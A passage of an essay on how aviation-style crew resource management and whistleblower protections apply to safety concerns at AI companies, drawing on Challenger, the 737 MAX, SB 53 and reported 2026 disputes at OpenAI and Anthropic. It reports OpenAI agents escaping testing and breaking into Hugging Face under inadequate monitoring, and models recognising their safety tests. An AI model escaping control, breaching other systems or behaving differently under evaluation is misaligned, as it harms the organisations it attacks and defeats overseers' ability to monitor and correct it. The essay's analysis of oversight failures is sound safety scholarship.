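The KLM captain's two crewmates could speak to him directly. In a company with thousands of employees, the manager who hears a warning is often not the person who decides. Barkett and colleagues use the term "structural secrecy" for how an ordinary division of labour keeps information from people with authority, even when nobody is hiding it. Airlines have extended CRM beyond pilots, but Helmreich and his co-authors suspected that this made the courses too general. An AI company might do better to train only the people who run safety tests and those who approve releases. Everyone else would probably benefit more from a good formal channel for reporting concerns within the company or to an outside body.

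Pilots also risk their own lives if they make a mistake. When an executive releases a faulty model, the harm usually falls on customers or strangers, while the company keeps the revenue. People who think AI could wipe out humanity can answer that the executive would die too, but this will influence only executives who believe it. Personal danger also doesn't guarantee caution. The KLM captain's own life was at risk, yet he didn't check the runway, apparently because he felt no doubt.

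An AI company that slows down may let a rival take the lead in a new technology. Airlines also compete, and the KLM captain had his own reasons to hurry, but a late flight does not carry that risk. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition among the leading AI laboratories, combined with the rivalry between the United States and China, creates pressure with few precedents outside wartime. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. But in the same statement Pachocki says that the world will need powerful AI for defence, which is a reason to keep building it.

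Safety and profit can go together. The National Academies cite Alcoa, which achieved a remarkable record in both between 1989 and 2000. But *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts how competition led Boeing to bypass certain checks on its updated 737, despite the aviation industry's emphasis on safety culture. CRM can help an employee explain a danger, but it doesn't relieve competitive pressure or reduce the cost to the company of heeding the warning.

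Confidentiality makes it harder for the researcher to know how strong her case is. Pilots in a cockpit see the same instruments and, interference aside, hear the same radio traffic. The researcher may have no access to another team's results, and the company can have good reasons to restrict them, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Barkett and colleagues recommend two arrangements from American aviation that could get more information out of companies. One is an independent investigator like the NTSB, which publishes its findings in full. The other is an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for the whole industry. Both would help companies learn from each other's mistakes, but probably too slowly to settle an argument ten days before a release.

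Finally, aviation regulators set safety standards and require airlines to train their crews in CRM. Campos and colleagues cite the FAA's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and write that, as of early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set itself a comparable limit. A company can start training without a rule, as United did years before the FAA had a programme that included CRM. But it can also cancel a voluntary course that interferes with a release.

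### Challenger and the power to delay

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued in a teleconference against launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, would fail in the cold. The launch went ahead, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

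An assertiveness course probably would not have helped these engineers. They had stated their concern and their evidence, with hours to spare. If people at AI companies are in the same position, CRM would train them to do what they already do.

CRM also teaches leaders to listen, but a manager who conscientiously checked the engineers' warning before the Challenger launch would have checked it against a standard that had already slipped. NASA's managers did hold a meeting about the danger, and Barkett and colleagues, relying on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the disaster, say that those who authorised the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, and the damage looked more acceptable each time a shuttle came back. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, a gradual process in which people come to regard a breach of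 safety standards as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. NASA also came to expect doubters to show that a launch was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

Training does not prevent this kind of drift. In a comment on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a forum post about how AI companies could become more reliable, a reader describes a laboratory for dangerous viruses where his wife worked. Staff trained for about a month and had to pass an exam, yet they put off replacing the filters in their protective suits. He thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened so far. The anecdote is second-hand, but it resembles the O-ring story.

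Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way, with each release that passes without catastrophe making the next one easier to approve. The manager who says that all recent models recognise tests now and then is reasoning this way. The researchers admit that they cannot prove this drift, because the resignations of safety researchers and the rewriting of company safety policies are consistent with normalization but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. To help tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. They also concede that an O-ring is much easier to inspect than a model, and that people in AI know more about these risks than NASA did at a comparable stage.

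Advocates of applying the cockpit model to AI companies want the companies to document safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and escalate them outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to release. They also want safety staff to be able to delay or halt a release even if those managers object.

A written reply would have helped the researcher, because her manager could no longer have let her demand lapse, though he could still have written a courteous refusal. Escalation would take the dispute to someone with less to lose from a delay, but that person may side with the company. FAA managers overruled their own engineers during the certification of the 737 MAX. According to Fortune (2025), the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the for-profit board without being a member. But even a strong committee can act only on the concerns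 that reach it. Of the measures Barkett and colleagues propose, only the power to delay would have kept Challenger on the ground without anyone having to persuade the managers.

Their case histories do not all support the same remedy. They write that insiders in all three cases raised concerns through the proper channels and lost, which fits Challenger and the 737 MAX but not their account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. There, operators handled anomalies informally, and the relevant information never reached anyone with the authority and knowledge to use it. Better habits of speaking and reporting might have helped in that case. An AI company could have both problems, with some warnings never reaching its leaders and others reaching them but changing nothing.

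An official critic may be a poor substitute for someone with the power to delay. Kroll and colleagues favour appointing critics, but they cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the rest of the team saw it as a procedural exercise. They also warn that a critic without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision may only make it look as though someone is scrutinising the product. The researcher in the example is sincere, but she would need the same protection and influence.

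Deciding who should be able to stop a release remains difficult. If any of several thousand employees could do so indefinitely, the company might never release anything, but giving that power only to the chief executive would change nothing. One possible solution comes from Kroll and colleagues, who say that what matters is whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a particular concern as decisive. For example, the company could agree to delay a release whenever anyone finds evidence that a model recognises its safety test. Barkett and colleagues would go further and require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release. The researcher's manager would then have to show that the model still passed when it did not recognise the test, instead of the researcher having to prove from four failures that the model was dangerous.

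## Raising concerns at AI companies: the rules and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

A researcher whose manager refuses to postpone a release can take her concern further. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers of the most advanced AI models to run an internal process for anonymous reports. Every month, they must tell the person who made a report what they have done about it. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

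The companies had reporting channels before that. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board-level Safety and Security Committee in June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It has since published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. Google DeepMind's staff come under the code of conduct of its parent company, Google, which runs a helpline and bans retaliation.

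These channels mostly suit someone who thinks a colleague has broken a rule, but the researcher in the earlier example is complaining that the company's test measured the wrong thing.

### How the written promises score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety policies of twelve AI developers in December 2025. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

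The median score for risk governance, which includes speak-up culture, was 20%. A company that matched the best score any developer achieved on each governance criterion would get 75%, so most developers could improve considerably by copying one another. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive whose job resembles that of a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. An employee with a safety concern needs risk officers and auditors who can investigate it without also being responsible for the release date. The researchers also found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

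The scores are based on companies' written commitments, which SaferAI warns may not reflect what the companies do. A company would lose marks for leaving an excellent hotline out of its safety policy, but not for ignoring calls to a hotline it had promised.

### What the law protects

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to provide a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent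 experts, and to tolerate public disclosure when other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged, though the confidentiality agreements may partly explain this.

Legislators have since dealt with part of this problem. The table compares SB 53 with a bill in the US Congress and with the European Union's rules.

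| Law | Who has protection | Where they can report | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state's Attorney General, federal authorities | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial and could lead to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage |
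| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Yes, if a company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | The company, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Only if it also breaches the Act, which requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks |

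SB 53 would probably not protect the researcher in the example if she had only her test result, because she would struggle to connect it to 50 deaths. The federal bill has no such threshold, so it would protect her better.

SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published safety policy, although SaferAI's researchers note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines give companies some reason to promise less. The researchers found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments about major steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to violate.

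The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, but the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation did not cover reports of AI Act violations until August 2026. People who go public keep that protection if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities have failed to act on their report.

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says California law generally protects people who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. A company would find it hard to keep anything secret if each employee could decide which outsiders to trust. But specialists at such a group may understand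 a technical warning better than a state lawyer would.

### Warning the executives

In 2026, AI company employees raised concerns with leaders who could act, spoke to outsiders, and resigned. CRM trains people only for the first of these.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who emailed the company's top executives to say that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

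The employees carried out the second step of graded assertion in writing, with months to spare. The KLM captain at least answered the engineer's question, though wrongly. According to the newspaper's account of their reply, the executives did not dispute that the monitoring was inadequate and gave a deadline as their reason for continuing. A CRM course might have taught them to ask what the employees had seen, but they would still have had to choose between better monitoring and the release date.

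The Times saw the messages, but it relied on the two employees for its report that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. It is also hard to know whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the employees' request was useful. However, OpenAI knew by then what the breach looked like, and an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

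Taking a concern directly to the board can be risky too. In 2024, thezvi's *OpenAI #8* recounted the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who wrote a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board and, by his own account, received an official warning from human resources for doing so. OpenAI later fired him. SB 53 now requires companies to send certain safety reports to their directors, so an employee whose concern qualifies no longer has to approach the board personally.

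### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI had let two outside organisations examine its records of the attack for six days. They were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, a research group. Korbak was the technical contact for their investigation.

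On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied any improper dealings with METR and denied telling a news site about concerns that OpenAI could not properly monitor its latest model, Astra. They feared that the company would use the firings to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access. They wrote that abrupt terminations like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that current employees had become afraid to speak.

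NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) details what each of them wrote online about what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that the company gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and did so only verbally, without specifying what he had said or when. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had needed the inbox for work and that the IT department had not removed her access when she later asked it to.

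Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the letter as saying he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them".

OpenAI rejected this account in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), writing that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. It also shared a memo in which a research leader had told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The research leader strongly agreed with the letter's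 recommendations, and OpenAI repeated its commitment to bringing in outside evaluators.

The company had good reason to take leaks seriously. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs and says the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A rival or a foreign government could learn a lot from such designs, even if whoever shared them only wanted to make the models safer.

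The two accounts are partly compatible. When OpenAI told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, it may have meant that he shared something he was not allowed to share. In that case, he could be right about the reason he was given, and OpenAI could be right that it did not fire him for raising concerns. Korbak answered that talking to METR was his job. But permission to talk to an evaluator does not include permission to share everything, so the dispute depends on what he shared and what the rules allowed.

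According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. This is weak evidence either way, because many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but the setting also deletes messages that might have settled the matter. The researchers maintain that they never gave confidential company information to anyone outside OpenAI.

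On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. The members called the three "apparent whistleblowers". Bullock, writing in the first days after the firings, declined to take a side because he did not know what the three had disclosed or to whom, but he added that the firings could be wrong even if they were legal.

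The public record does not show which rules, if any, each researcher broke, or whether OpenAI has treated other employees the same way for similar breaches. Its treatment of other employees would be especially informative. The researchers' account would be much more plausible if OpenAI had only reprimanded people who handled information just as carelessly but had never criticised its safety work, whereas firing those people too would make the company's account much more plausible.

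The firings could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Wang wrote that remaining employees would conclude that they could be next "without being told why". A just culture works only if people know roughly what separates an honest mistake from reckless conduct. An employee who has to deal with METR next month cannot learn this from OpenAI's public statements, so her safest course is to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal, but it could still publish an anonymised example of what staff may and may not share with evaluators.

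### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the month before, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He announced his resignation on X, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

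Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had been at the company for four months and that the shares would have vested after six. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion of Anthropic's technology, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He was warning about the companies' incentives and had not reported a particular test or decision, so a reporting channel would have had little to investigate.

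*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger could hardly have said this so openly in a company where rank kept everyone quiet. But he could not settle the matter himself, and the people who had that power could share Coxon's fears and still continue because they expected their rivals to continue.

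An employee who resigns is freer to speak but loses access to test results and meetings, and therefore most of the chance to catch the next problem early. CRM does not address this choice, because a copilot cannot leave in mid-flight. Employees who stay can lower their personal risk by speaking as a group. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The letter used the word "pacing", which Wang had coined.

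### Fears about unreleased models

*Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in late November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described arguments over whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at more than one company felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

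An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security work. Such a delay is better evidence than a statement of values because the company lost time, but it doesn't show whether the employees' warnings caused it.

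Two dozen anonymous sources can show that a dispute exists, but not how many of their colleagues agree with them. It is also unclear how many of them told executives about their fears before speaking to a reporter. If most did, they were in the same position as the two employees who emailed OpenAI's leaders before the Hugging Face attack, and more training in speaking up would add little. If most did not, their companies have the problem CRM was designed to address.
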